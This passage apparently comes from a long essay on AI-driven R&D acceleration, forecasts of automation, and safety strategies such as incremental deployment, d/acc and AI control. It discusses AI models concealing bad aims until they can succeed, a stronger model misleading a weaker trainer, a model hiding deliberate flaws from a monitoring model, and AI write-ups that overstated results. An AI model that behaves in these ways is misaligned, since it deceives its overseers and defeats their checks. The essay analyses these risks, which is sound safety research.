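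Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence.

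The cause of the speedup is also in dispute. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computers for experiments. His model assumes that progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. To double the pace without more computing power, AI would have to multiply research labor by 3.5. Quadrupling research computing would multiply the pace by nearly 1.9 with no extra labor. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found growth of that size in the company's total computing budget, though much of that budget goes to serving customers.

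Another explanation is a one-time gain from models that reason at length before answering, which doesn't depend on AI systems doing research. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributed the acceleration it found, on three of four measures, to reasoning models. If this is right, the faster pace is real but won't necessarily keep increasing.

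Direct tests of AI as a researcher give mixed results. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude used the computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

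Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested AI models on a harder problem, inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Their write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

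These results are compatible if AI is good at choosing experiments within a defined project but still poor at inventing new approaches. A company can get a large speedup from the first skill alone. If AI makes half of its research ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the company finishes about 1.8 times as fast. To go far beyond that, AI would have to speed up the other half. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, made a similar distinction, estimating that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but had sped up overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

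Measurement is also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded at one test of reproducing published research about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score 15 months later, so the test could no longer show much improvement.

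Forecasts differ by more than a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That would give governments time to write several rounds of laws and correct their mistakes, but if Patel is right, Illinois's first required audits would begin at about the time AI matched the best human AI researchers.

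Limits on computing power are the strongest reason to expect that AI progress won't accelerate out of control, since new ideas need testing and some work well only in very large, expensive training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agreed that such ideas make a rapid acceleration from better software alone less likely, but judged the effect small. He asked AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), did not want to wait for an answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though he considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

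### The AI system as the adversary

Adaptation buffers are a response to people who misuse AI. Toner was "much less sanguine" that adaptation would help against AI systems that take control themselves, because societies have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than people.

OpenAI is more optimistic that it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It tests each model before and after release and keeps several layers of protection in case one fails. It also wants safety methods that improve as models do, and reports using its o1 model's reasoning ability to improve that model's behavior. It concedes that nobody has yet proved such methods will work on superintelligence.

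In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this hope by using a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train GPT-4, as a stand-in for people training an AI more capable than themselves. With the best method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its teacher. The method worked much less well for training a model to judge which chatbot answers people would prefer. The experiment also didn't test the most dangerous case, in which the stronger model tries to mislead its teacher.

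Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that lessons from weak AI systems may not apply to stronger ones. Developers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over. The methods then have to work on the first AI that could succeed, when a failure may leave no second chance. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. Growing in small steps doesn't remove the problem, since one of those steps still has to produce the first AI capable of taking over.

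Reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, Clara Collier (2025) objected that its argument depends on a sharp break between weak and strong systems, which it does too little to establish. If the first dangerous system is only slightly more capable than one that people have studied closely, most of what they learned should still apply. This is a good objection if models behave similarly just before and just after they become dangerous. But a small gain in ability could greatly change a model's behavior if the model had been behaving well only because it expected any misbehavior to fail.

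A quiet release is strong evidence that a model has good aims only if a model with bad aims would probably have revealed them. If an observer initially thinks good and bad aims are equally likely, and a weak model with bad aims would give itself away 80% of the time, a year without trouble raises the chance of good aims to 83%. If it would give itself away only 5% of the time, the chance rises only to 51%. Developers can therefore learn a lot from incremental deployment about mistakes that models don't hide, but very little about whether a model is waiting to act on bad aims.

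In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This doesn't show that OpenAI's approach will fail. But OpenAI needs a safety record that becomes more reassuring as models get stronger, and a record that depends on models being weak becomes less reassuring.

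### Building the defenses first

The most general reply to these worries is that defenders also gain from AI and can get a head start. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" is short for acceleration. He argued that people should speed up the technologies that make defense easier, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether information is true.

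Software provides some evidence that defenders can remove a whole class of flaws. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024) reported that errors in how programs handle memory fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google's programmers had started writing most new code in languages that prevent such errors. They did not have to rewrite all the old code, because its flaws became fewer as people found and fixed them. Preventing these errors works equally well against a student and a powerful AI, but the reduction took five years even with Google's highly skilled engineers.

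Early access, as in Project Glasswing, is a faster version of the same idea. Toner supports using frontier models to defend against weaker ones, and wants new abilities built into widely used security software before attackers can get those abilities. She expects this to work to some extent in some cases, and sees it as only one part of the preparation.

Building general defenses first is most useful against several threats at once. Clean indoor air would slow the spread of both a natural flu and an engineered virus, and nobody would have to identify the virus first. The protection can therefore be in place before the first attack, which also makes it partly useful against harms too large to learn from by trial and error. This approach is much less reassuring if a single failure would be catastrophic, because even good filters let some particles through.

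An unreleased model can give defenders an excellent head start if its developer lets them use it or tells them what it can do. Otherwise, only the developer benefits. If AI starts to accelerate its own development, defenders will be able to design remedies faster too, but hospitals will still need time to install them. Buterin recognized this limit in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he supported making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

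Defensive technology offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, because there is no attacker to keep out. A company can replace its managers with AI without breaching any defense, and better AI security might make it more comfortable doing so. The decentralized technology Buterin favors could help people keep some independence from governments and large companies, but it would not give them back their economic importance.

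The reply is only partly convincing when the adversary is itself an AI system. Secure software and careful DNA companies would hinder a rogue AI, as they would a human criminal. Responding to *AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario let the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improved. But defenders who rely on the best AI to build and run those defenses may be relying on the system they need protection from.

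One way around this is to have a weaker, more trusted model watch a stronger one. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested this in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs and sometimes try to hide a deliberate flaw in them, while GPT-3.5 checked its work with a small amount of human help. Their methods did substantially better than simpler checks. The trusted model must be able to spot what the stronger one is doing, so the approach works better when the steps between models are small. It also depends on developers stopping when the next step is too large for the checker.
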